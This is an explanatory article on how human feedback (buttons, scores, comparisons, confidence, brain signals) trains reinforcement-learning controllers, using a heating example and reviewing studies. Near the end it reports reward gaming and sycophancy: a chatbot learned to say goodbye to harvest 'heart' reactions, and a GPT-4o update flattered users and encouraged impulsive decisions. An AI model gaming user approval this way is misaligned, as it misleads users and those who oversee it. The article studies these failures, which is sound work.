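# Human preference signals in reinforcement-learning controllers: scalar feedback, its limits, and what richer feedback with confidence scores could add

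## How a person's judgement enters a learning controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward, over time. In the textbook version, a designer writes the reward as a formula. This suits a game like chess, which *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives as an example of a task with a clear goal but no clear way to reach it.

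Many goals are hard to write as a formula. Whether a room is comfortable, for example, is for the person in it to judge, and a formula meant to replace that judgement is easy to get wrong. Researchers therefore let people judge the controller's behaviour and derive the reward from their judgements, a practice known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two independent papers from 2011. Each judgement is usually brief, such as a label of good or bad, a choice between two behaviours, or a score of 7 out of 10.

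### A heating controller and its occupant

Suppose a program switches the heating in a flat on or off every 15 minutes, and the occupant is sometimes too cold. The controller, or policy, is the rule that maps what the system observes to an action, in this case "on" or "off". The state is the information the controller acts on, such as the indoor and outdoor temperature, the hour and whether anyone is home. Each step then brings a reward, which might be +2 if the occupant is comfortable for those 15 minutes, −1 if the occupant is cold, and −1 if the program heats an empty flat.

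Training aims at a large return, which is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them step by step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the occupant will be home in 15 minutes. If the controller heats now, its rewards are −1, 2 and 2. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 2.42. If it waits, its rewards are 0, then −1 when the occupant walks into a cold flat, then 2, for a return of 0 − 0.9 + 1.62 = 0.72. Heating now has the higher return, so the controller preheats. With γ = 0, only the first reward would count, and the controller would leave the heating off.

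### Two places for a judgement

If the occupant has a button marked "too cold", the obvious way to use a press is as reward, which defines what the controller should aim for. In the simplest version, each press gives a reward of −1. But a controller that acts every quarter-hour takes 96 steps a day, and training may take years' worth of days, so no occupant could judge every step.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced the same problem with video games and simulated robots, where controllers needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They showed people pairs of segments (clips one to two seconds long) and asked which was better. They used the answers to fit a reward model, a function that predicts the reward of behaviour nobody has judged, and trained the controller on its predictions. People judged less than 1% of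 the system's interactions with its environment.

The press can also go into the state, where it helps the controller infer the current occupant and situation. A guest who feels the cold may press the button twice in an hour. If the state includes recent presses, the controller can heat more for this guest tonight and go back to normal tomorrow, without any retraining. Some methods go further and give the controller an explicit description of the person's preferences. Including presses in the state helps only if the reward is related to comfort. If presses affect only the reward, the controller learns a compromise that suits the average occupant, unless something else in the state identifies who is there.

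The controller in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025) uses occupants' overrides in both its state and its reward. It records each 15-minute step as 1 if the occupant switched the HVAC on, −1 if they switched it off, and 0 if they left it alone. The state includes the last 16 entries, which cover four hours. The reward is the negative of a weighted sum of electricity cost and "discomfort cost". When the occupant overrides the controller, the discomfort cost adds up the earlier overrides in the record, giving recent ones the most weight. When the occupant is home and does nothing, the controller gets a small bonus.

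Liang and colleagues used a simulated teacher instead of a real occupant. This was a program that computed feedback from a known preference, here 22°C. Its chance of overriding a wrong action rose with the square of the distance from that temperature, from one in nine at one degree off to certain at three. The controller was not given the preferred temperature and had to learn it from the overrides, which it did only moderately well. Averaged over all settings, including some that put little weight on comfort, the temperature was more than three degrees off for 10.24% of the time the flat was occupied, against 3.13% for a simple thermostat rule that was given the target.

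One of their tests exposes a weakness in using complaints as reward. When they made the simulated occupant less likely to respond, capping the probability at 50%, the total cost fell slightly. The rooms were no more comfortable, but the cost calculation treated fewer complaints as less discomfort.

A controller can also use information about a person in its state without using their judgement in its reward. The heating and cooling system in *adaPARL* (2023) uses the person's current activity, one of four, as its state and computes the reward from a standard estimate of thermal comfort. The person doesn't have to give any feedback, but the estimate has to be right for that person.

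### What a person can be asked

Occupants can give feedback in ways other than pressing a button. The table lists the main kinds of feedback, with an example answer for each.

| Feedback | Question | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Was the heating good or bad last night? | "Bad" |
| Score | How good was it, from 1 to 10? | "7" |
| Comparison | Was Monday or Tuesday evening better? | "Monday" |
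| Ranking | Can you put three evenings in order? | "Monday, Wednesday, Tuesday" |
| Preference strength | How much better was Monday than Tuesday? | "Slightly" |
| Confidence score | How sure are you that Monday was better? | "80%" |
| Multi-dimensional | How were comfort and energy use, separately? | "Comfort 8, energy use 4" |

The list is not exhaustive, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies feedback along nine dimensions. Usage also varies. Strictly, scalar feedback is any judgement given as one number on a scale, so binary feedback is its simplest case, but studies that contrast the two use "scalar" only for scales with more than two values. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for instance, uses whole numbers from 1 to 10 for ratings, and "better", "worse" or "equal" for comparisons. Multi-dimensional feedback can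 also be given as comparisons instead of scores. In the "attribute feedback" of *Uni-RLHF* (2024), people compare two segments on each aspect separately, which is meant for problems with too many aspects to capture in a single number.

The kind of answer determines how a reward model learns from it. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two most common methods. With a score of 7, training adjusts the model until its predicted rewards for that evening add up to about 7. An answer of "Monday" gives the model no number to match. Muslimani and Taylor code this kind of answer as 1 if the person prefers one particular segment of the pair, 0 if the person prefers the other, and 0.5 for a tie. To learn from that code, the model needs a rule that turns two predicted returns into a probability of each answer.

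### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952; Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez note that it is a special case of the Plackett-Luce model, which handles rankings. If behaviours A and B have returns R(A) and R(B), the chance that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

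Christiano and colleagues compare predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

If Monday evening has a return of 2 and Tuesday evening a return of 1, the formula gives a 73.1% chance that the occupant picks Monday. Adding 10 to both returns leaves the chance unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling the original returns to 4 and 2 raises the difference from 1 to 2 and the chance to 88.1%.

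Comparisons of this kind do not identify the level of the reward. An occupant who loves both evenings may give the same answers as one who can barely stand either. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the "position of the rewards is underdetermined" and shift their predicted rewards to an average of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model is a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

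*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves, however, that the level does become identifiable when people compare segments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty segment. In the flat, adding 10 to the reward of every quarter-hour adds 40 to each one-hour segment, so the predicted preference between two such segments doesn't change. A two-hour segment gains 80, which changes the predicted chance that someone prefers it to a one-hour segment.

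The doubling is more troublesome because it changes the prediction from 73.1% to 88.1%. Choices reveal scale here only because the formula has already fixed how noisy people are. In the reasoning Kaufmann and colleagues set out, a person perceives each option's value with a random disturbance added, perhaps from mood or faulty memory, and chooses whichever seems higher at that moment. If the difference between the two disturbances follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows, provided that the spread of the curve equals 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) spells out. That value is set by convention rather than measured.

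A more general version multiplies the returns by a "rationality coefficient" β, which is large for a precise judge and near zero for one who answers at random. With β = 2, returns of 2 and 1 give an 88.1% chance of preferring the first option, the same as returns of 4 and 2 with β = 1. The same answers could therefore come from an occupant with mild preferences who judges precisely, or from one with preferences twice as strong and twice the noise. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the coefficient cannot be estimated from the choices alone. Estimating it requires calibration questions about behaviour whose reward the researcher already knows, and these don't exist for most tasks.

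The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice is. If an occupant picks Monday in 94% of repeated comparisons, the plain formula gives a gap of 2.75 between the evenings, but the formula with the 10% allowance gives about 4.5.

Skalse and colleagues point out that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption and with unlimited data, a judge who sometimes errs reveals more about two returns than one who never does. The error rate depends on the gap between the returns, so it can be used to work out the size of that gap. A judge who never errs always picks the higher return, whether the difference is slight or vast, which reveals little beyond the order. They stress that this result relies "very heavily" on the exact form of the noise.

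The unknown scale of the comfort reward matters because the controller must weigh comfort against the electricity bill, which is in euros or dollars. Doubling the comfort reward while leaving the bill unchanged will make the controller use more electricity, even though the occupant's answers have not changed. If comfort were the only goal, doubling every reward would leave the best heating schedule the same.

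### Which one, by how much, and how sure

Three separate facts underlie the occupant's answer "Monday": the direction of the preference (Monday was better than Tuesday), its strength (how much better the occupant found Monday), and the occupant's certainty (how sure they are of the answer).

People are often more certain of their strong preferences than of their slight ones. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), people who compared answers from language models also marked how much better the preferred one was, and the slight preferences contained more mistakes than the strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model predicts roughly this pattern. But a person can also be certain of a slight preference or unsure of a strong one. If two evenings were identical except that one cost a cent less to heat, the occupant will be quite sure of preferring the cheaper one, though the difference hardly matters. An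 occupant who has not yet slept through a new night setting may suspect that it would be far worse than the old one, but have little confidence in that judgement.

Some methods train on soft labels, which are targets between 0 and 1 instead of a definite choice, but a single number can have several meanings. A soft label of 0.7 for Monday could mean that Monday was moderately better, that the occupant is 70% sure, or that seven out of ten people chose it. A label of 0.5 is also ambiguous. Kaufmann and colleagues describe studies that let people decline a hard choice because the options seem alike, because they are unsure, or because the options cannot be compared, and researchers commonly treat all three as "equally good". Christiano and colleagues avoided part of this confusion by recording ties as an even split and discarding pairs that people said they could not compare.

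A confidence score is a person's own statement of how certain they are of a judgement. An algorithm can also estimate how far to trust the judgement without asking the person, which is called inferred confidence. A stated "80% sure" is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that judgements made with 80% confidence prove right, or come out the same when repeated, about 80% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much feedback is worth asking people for. Supporters of good-or-bad signals say that frequent, quick verdicts are enough to teach a controller. Those who prefer comparisons argue that people find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to put a number on either. Another approach gives the controller a person's preferences as part of the state, so that one controller can serve people who want different things. Others favour asking how strong a preference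 is, because each answer then carries more information and fewer are needed. Advocates of confidence scores want training to give less weight to answers people are unsure of. Proponents of multi-dimensional feedback argue that a single verdict on the heating cannot show whether the person objected to the cold or the bill.

Much of the disagreement is over two questions. The first is whether enough choices can, on their own, show how strong a preference is, or whether the strength a model infers from them mostly reflects the model's noise assumption. The second is whether people's scores and stated confidence are reliable enough to use. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes scalar feedback as "significantly more expressive" than comparisons, but warns that annotators often do not know how to quantify success and that their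 scores are less consistent from one person to the next.

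## The case for teaching with good-or-bad signals

The simplest way to teach a controller is with two buttons, one for "good" and one for "bad". In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone compare this with taking over the controls to demonstrate the task. The same two buttons work for every task, while a demonstrator needs controls made for each one, and some machines, such as an arm with many joints, are too complicated to steer by hand. Judging a task also takes less expertise than performing it. The occupant of a flat can tell that it is cold without knowing when the boiler should have started. Knox and colleagues expect judging to take less concentration too. Because the controller keeps running during teaching, the teacher can see what it currently gets wrong and give feedback on those mistakes.

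MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that animal trainers use signals this simple to teach animals to guide the blind and find mines. The researchers taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one separately. However, the teacher was one of the researchers and had a third button, worth +4, for special praise.

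Beginners had more trouble with the buttons in a pilot study by Knox and colleagues. Sixteen students in an introductory computer science course taught two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, once with the buttons and once by demonstration. Demonstration gave better results on both tasks. The gap almost disappeared in results from the method each student used second, but few students had started with demonstration, so this comparison is weak. Demonstrating probably felt like playing a video game, while the buttons, though simple, took some getting used to.

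A little practice may fix that. Supporters of good-or-bad signals also disagree about something more basic, which is what a press of "good" means.

### Four meanings of one press

Suppose the controller switches the heating on at six in the evening and the occupant presses "good". The system records this as f = +1. It would record "bad" as −1.

In early interactive learning, researchers treated the press as ordinary reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, fed people's signals to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return to expect from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a new target:

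Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[f + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Thomaz and colleagues used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. If the estimate for "on" is 2 and the best estimate in the next state is 3, the target is 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25, and the estimate rises to 2.375. Most of that target, 2.25, is estimated future praise.

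TAMER, an algorithm that Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe and build on, leaves future praise out. It treats the press as a sample of the person's approval and learns to predict that approval, R̂. In its simplest form the update is

R̂(s, a) ← R̂(s, a) + α[f − R̂(s, a)]

If the predicted approval for "on" was 0.5 and α is 0.2, the press raises it to 0.6. The controller then takes the action with the highest predicted approval, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. The justification is Knox and colleagues' assumption that a teacher watches "with a model of that behavior's long-term effects", so approval at six o'clock already reflects how warm the person expects the flat to be at seven.

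MacGlashan and colleagues take "good" to mean "better than what you usually do". The technical term for this quantity is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the return to expect if the controller carries on as usual. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't estimate reward at all. It uses each press to adjust the controller's settings, θ, directly. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applies COACH to deep neural networks, the change follows

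θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the controller takes action a, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. "Good" moves θ in that direction and "bad" moves it the opposite way. Suppose the controller has a 60% chance of switching the heating on. With a common type of controller (softmax) and a learning rate of 0.5, one "good" raises the chance to about 69%, and one "bad" lowers it to about 50%.

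Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat the press as evidence about which action is right. They assume that the teacher's labels are correct with a fixed probability C. If an action has received Δ more "good" labels than "bad" ones, Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, gives

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one net "good" label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. With C = 0.55, ten give only 88%, and with C = 0.5 the labels are noise, so the probability never changes. The controller multiplies these probabilities by the ones it has learned by trial and error, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if two net "good" labels give "on" a probability of 94% and the controller's own experience gives it 30%, the combined probability is 87%.

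Policy shaping needs only an estimate of C, whereas anyone who converts "good" into reward and adds it to another reward must decide how many points it is worth. Griffith and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, and the best value depended on the game and on how reliable the teacher was. In Pac-Man, a value of 1,000 helped one rival method when the teacher was right 80% of the time, but made learning much slower than with no teacher when the teacher was right 55% of the time. Policy shaping still has limits. C describes the teacher as a whole, so a hesitant press counts as much as a certain one, and the formula gives the probability that an action is the best without measuring how much better it is. The teacher in these tests was also simulated and labelled actions by a fixed answer key.

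Algorithms even differ in how they treat a step without feedback. In COACH and policy shaping, such a step changes nothing. Q-learning and some versions of TAMER treat it as a reward of zero, so an action's estimated value can fall because the teacher has stopped praising it.

### Why approval can keep a task from ending

Reading approval as ordinary reward leads to a trap. Suppose a robot is five steps from its charging dock, its owner approves of every step with +1, and the lesson ends when the robot docks. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the dock earns

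1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ = 4.9

If the owner is just as encouraging while the robot drives in circles, circling forever earns a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so a controller that maximises return will circle. To make docking worthwhile, the owner would have to make the last press worth more than 100 ordinary ones. The same problem arises whenever approvals outweigh disapprovals over a loop, even if the owner doesn't like the circling.

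A lower discount factor weakens the trap. At 0.75, circling is worth 4 and docking 3.05, and a last press worth slightly more than 4 would make docking worth more than circling. At 0, only the next press counts, and the robot docks as long as the owner prefers each step towards the dock to the alternatives.

Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits" and argue that people create them all the time because they praise more than they punish. Of 46 people who trained programs in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of those teaching Tetris gave more positive reward overall even though their programs could not clear ten lines a game.

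To see how this affects learning, Knox and Stone trained new controllers with different discount factors, using reward models from 19 people who had taught the hill-climbing car. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 controllers got the worst possible score, and at 0.99, 18 did. The best results came at low discount factors. However, those 19 people had taught a short-sighted program and may have adapted their feedback to it.

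Knox and Stone therefore ran a live version, in which people recruited online taught a robot to cross a small grid under a randomly chosen discount factor. Performance again fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit. Punishing more did not reliably prevent these circuits, since half of the teachers who gave mostly negative reward still created one.

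Knox and Stone found that researchers had been avoiding this problem without describing it. Designers who write a reward as a formula rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9, but researchers working with human reward had mostly used 0.7 to 0.9, and TAMER uses 0. The drawback of short-sighted learning is that the teacher has to approve the route step by step, because the controller never learns the goal.

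Another remedy is to send the robot straight back to the start after it reaches the goal, so that the task never ends and the robot can keep earning approval. With this change, robots learned about as well with a discount factor of 0.99 as with lower ones, and they learned more about the goal. Of the 19 that mastered the task at 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten of the tested squares off the usual path. When Knox and Stone blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way round, while no robot with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

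A heating controller's task has no end, so this version of the trap doesn't apply. Adding the same amount of approval at every step wouldn't change its best schedule. But the remedy worked in a grid of only 30 squares, where the program could keep recalculating the value of every square. When Knox and Stone concentrated the recalculation on squares near the robot, as larger tasks require, performance fell sharply even though the task had no end. Rewards learned from comparisons can have a similar problem in tasks that end, since comparisons often don't determine the overall level of the reward.

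### What people mean when they press

Two studies from the 2000s and 2010s that shaped this dispute used learners simple enough to train in a single session. Their tests of algorithms are now mainly of historical interest, but the studies also recorded how people teach.

In the older study, Thomaz and colleagues asked 18 people to teach a character in a simulated kitchen to bake a cake. Participants sent any value from −1 to +1 by dragging a bar with the mouse, and they could click on an object to show what the message was about. Although the instructions described these messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, which makes no sense as a comment on anything the character had done. They were apparently trying to point out what to use next. Q-learning cannot represent a hint about the future and credits the reward to what has just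 happened.

Their participants also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average, and most did so even in the first quarter of the lesson, when the character was still doing badly. They gave more rewards per action as the lesson went on, apparently because they could see that the character was learning, although Q-learning benefits most from early rewards. All but one still taught the task successfully, so a learner can succeed despite misinterpreting some of its feedback.

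MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's ratings of an action depend on how the learner behaved before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed it behaving that way twice. On the third run, every dog took the same "alright" route, which was safe but roundabout. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to +50. Ratings for the first step of that run averaged +9.8 from workers whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

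The same step therefore earned praise or punishment depending on what the dog had done before. This counts against TAMER and policy shaping, which both assume a fixed judgement of each action, but it supports COACH only loosely. If a dog always takes the "alright" route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it. They did so at least as much as they punished a good dog for getting worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. People seem to judge a step against what they expected, and perhaps also against the behaviour they ultimately want.

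MacGlashan and colleagues then ran each algorithm with three kinds of simulated teacher. One rewarded only results, one approved of each correct action, and one gave the exact advantage of each action over the learner's current behaviour.

| Algorithm | Teacher rewards results | Teacher approves correct actions | Teacher judges improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learns well | Falls into positive circuits | Struggles; 14% of runs still do badly after 100 attempts |
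| TAMER | Can fail to learn | Learns best | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improve |
| COACH | Poor, but reasonable once a press also credits earlier steps | Learns well | Learns best |

Each algorithm did best with the teacher it was designed for, so the choice between them depends on how people actually teach. COACH did best when the teacher and algorithm were mismatched. Even so, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version converges under all three.

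MacGlashan and colleagues showed a case in which praise made the wheeled robot abandon a correct action. They used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, rewarding this with many rapid presses, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. They gave it a single press of praise, and it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying, and one press was so far below that prediction that the estimate for staying fell below the estimate for moving. In COACH, any positive press makes the action more likely.

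### Brain signals, hearts and thumbs

Some recent work collects verdicts without asking people to stop and judge. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, dispense with the button press altogether. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. A decoder turns the recording into a probability p that the person noticed an error, and the controller's total reward is

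r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

where r_env is the ordinary task reward, for success and for avoiding collisions, and α is now the weight on the brain signal. If the decoder is undecided, at p = 0.5, it adds nothing. At p = 0.9 and a weight of 0.3, it subtracts 0.12.

The task was to move an object past obstacles with a simulated robot arm. The success rate was 0.22 without the brain signal. It rose to 0.37 when the signal had a weight of 0.3 and fell to 0.14 at 0.5, where the arm had the fewest collisions but apparently moved too cautiously to finish. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.45 at the best weight. The brain signals came from existing recordings of 12 people watching a robot, so nobody was reacting to this arm. The experiment shows that a controller can learn with a noisy error signal of this kind, but it does not yet show that a person wearing electrodes could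 teach it.

The right weight for the feedback is hard to know in advance. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), an earlier study with a similar task, used 1 − p as the reward and tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The highest worked best, even though it was larger than the weight that did harm in the later study. Like the points in Pac-Man, a good-or-bad verdict has no inherent value relative to other rewards. The decoder's probability doesn't provide that value either. A p of 0.9 means the decoder is fairly sure the person noticed an error, but the error could still be trivial.

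Meta used a more familiar signal in its AI chatbot, where users can mark a message with a heart, the "Love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages do. They labelled messages without a heart 0, although a user who doesn't react may still be satisfied. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

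Hearts went up by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and in some conversations the most heavily trained version said goodbye at every turn. The chatbot had learned to say goodbye more because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one.

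Hearts carry information. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in users' hearts. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. But a heart doesn't show what the user liked, and much of what the reward model picked up was a warm tone. Han and colleagues found the model poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked the chatbot down for correctly refusing a request.

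OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users too much, validate their doubts, stoke their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not measure how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

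In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". That is a problem for TAMER's assumption that the person pressing the button has already allowed for long-term effects. Someone watching a robot cross a grid can do this, but a user who has just received a flattering answer about a risky decision usually can't, and may press thumbs-up long before the consequences arrive.

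The same kind of rating also helped the update pass its pre-launch checks. OpenAI tries out new models on a small number of users and looks at measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and these users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and launched because of the positive user signals. It has since committed to letting expert judgements block a launch even when the user tests look good.

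## The case for asking people only which behaviour is better

A thumbs-up depends on the user's standard, which can change, as it did for the workers who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog. Scores have the same weakness, so an occupant might give a mild, slightly stuffy evening 7 out of 10 in January and 5 in April.

Supporters of comparisons conclude that people have no stable inner scale for giving scores, but can still tell which of two things they like better. They would show the occupant two evenings and ask which was better. The occupant would judge both by the standard they have that day, and an algorithm can work out scores from many such choices.

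Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, design a controller on the premise that people compare behaviours more reliably than they score them. They support it by citing Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's study of choices between gambles, which found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. That finding fits the premise, but Kahneman and Tversky did not test the premise itself.

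Comparing behaviours is less physically tiring than demonstrating them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared workload ratings from 12 people who answered comparison questions about a robot arm with ratings from 12 others who had guided an arm by hand. The first group rated physical demand at 3.8 on average, and the second rated it at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly, so comparing may take about as much thought as demonstrating.

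### From choices to a reward

Most work with comparisons is still built on the loop that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the flat, the system would sample two segments of the controller's behaviour, such as an hour on Monday and an hour on Tuesday, and the occupant would pick the better one. The system would then store the pair with a label y, which is 1 if the occupant picked Monday and 0 if they picked Tuesday.

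The next step is to fit the reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the returns it predicts for the two segments into P, the probability that the occupant picks Monday. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss

L = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the person made. Suppose the occupant chose Monday, but the model predicts a return of 1 for Monday and 2 for Tuesday. Then P is 26.9% and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two predictions, P rises to 73.1% and the loss falls to 0.31. Nobody has to tell the model what either hour was worth.

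The controller then trains on the predicted rewards using ordinary reinforcement learning, and after a while the system asks about a new pair. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models to the same answers and asked about the pairs on which their predictions disagreed most. In some tasks this method worked worse than picking pairs at random.

The questions have to continue during training because the controller's behaviour changes, and a reward model fitted only to early behaviour can be badly wrong about later behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, a controller for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

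Later methods mostly try to learn from fewer answers. PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, lets the controller explore without any reward before the first question, so that people have more varied behaviour to compare. It also stores past behaviour and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes, so that the controller can keep learning from it.

Even so, the usual tests on simulated robot arms take thousands of comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 for pressing a button and 10,000 for sweeping a puck into a hole. At five seconds an answer, 5,000 comparisons would take a person almost seven hours, so a simulated teacher usually answers them.

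Cao and colleagues reduce the number by starting from a rough guess at the reward:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a)

Here r₀ is a fixed formula, such as the negative of the distance between the robot's hand and the object. The system learns r′, a correction between −1 and 1, from comparisons. In the flat, r₀ could penalise each degree away from 21°C, and the system would learn the exceptions from the occupant's choices.

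PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% when the number of questions per round was cut from 50 to 5. The method that learns a correction to a starting formula, written by hand or by a language model, still succeeded at least 85% of the time. It even reached 100% on one task with the formula's sign reversed, because the learned correction cancelled the formula. On a door-unlocking task, however, it learned more slowly with the reversed formula than PEBBLE did with no starting formula.

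### Tuning an exoskeleton by feel

Engineers can also use comparisons to tune a machine's settings directly, without reinforcement learning. A hip exoskeleton is a motorised brace that helps swing the wearer's thighs during walking. The right force and timing vary from person to person. Engineers often tune these settings to reduce the energy the wearer burns, but measuring that energy is slow and noisy, and it doesn't capture comfort or balance.

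Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, asked eight people to compare 12 pairs of assistance profiles. The algorithm drew the profiles from a batch of 40 random ones and learned a reward as a weighted sum of six features, such as the strength and timing of the push. The participants ended up with clearly different profiles, and their choices remained consistent when they compared their preferred profile with altered versions of it. But a weighted sum can only represent a preference for more or less of a feature, such as an earlier push, and not for a value in the middle.

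Preference-based Bayesian optimisation removes that restriction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* to tune six numbers that set the timing and strength of the push at three points in the stride. For every possible setting x, the algorithm keeps an estimate m(x) of how much the wearer would like it and a measure c(x) of that estimate's uncertainty. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings get similar estimates, so each answer also informs the estimates for settings the wearer hasn't tried.

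After each choice, the algorithm updates its estimates with a close relative of the Bradley-Terry formula that assumes normally distributed noise. It then looks for the setting with the highest value of

m(x) + √β · c(x)

The larger β is, the more the algorithm favours settings with uncertain estimates over those that already look good. It uses a different β to choose each setting in the next pair. Suppose one setting has an estimate of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has 0.4 with an uncertainty of 0.3. If √β is 1.5, they score 0.75 and 0.85, so the algorithm picks the less familiar setting. If √β is 0.5, they score 0.65 and 0.55, so it picks the likely favourite. The wearer then compares the two chosen settings. Both values of β shrink as answers come in, so later comparisons explore less.

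Five healthy people, all familiar with the device, made 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds. A session took about 21 minutes on average, including a final check in which they compared the tuned profile with random ones. In that check, they chose the tuned profile 90.7% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance.

A random profile is a weak comparison, though, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the tuned profile with a good standard one. They took physical measurements from only two or three participants. With the tuned assistance, these participants used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy on a treadmill than when they wore the device with assistance off, but only 8.6% to 13.0% less than when they walked without the device. The second saving is smaller because carrying the 3.8 kg device takes energy.

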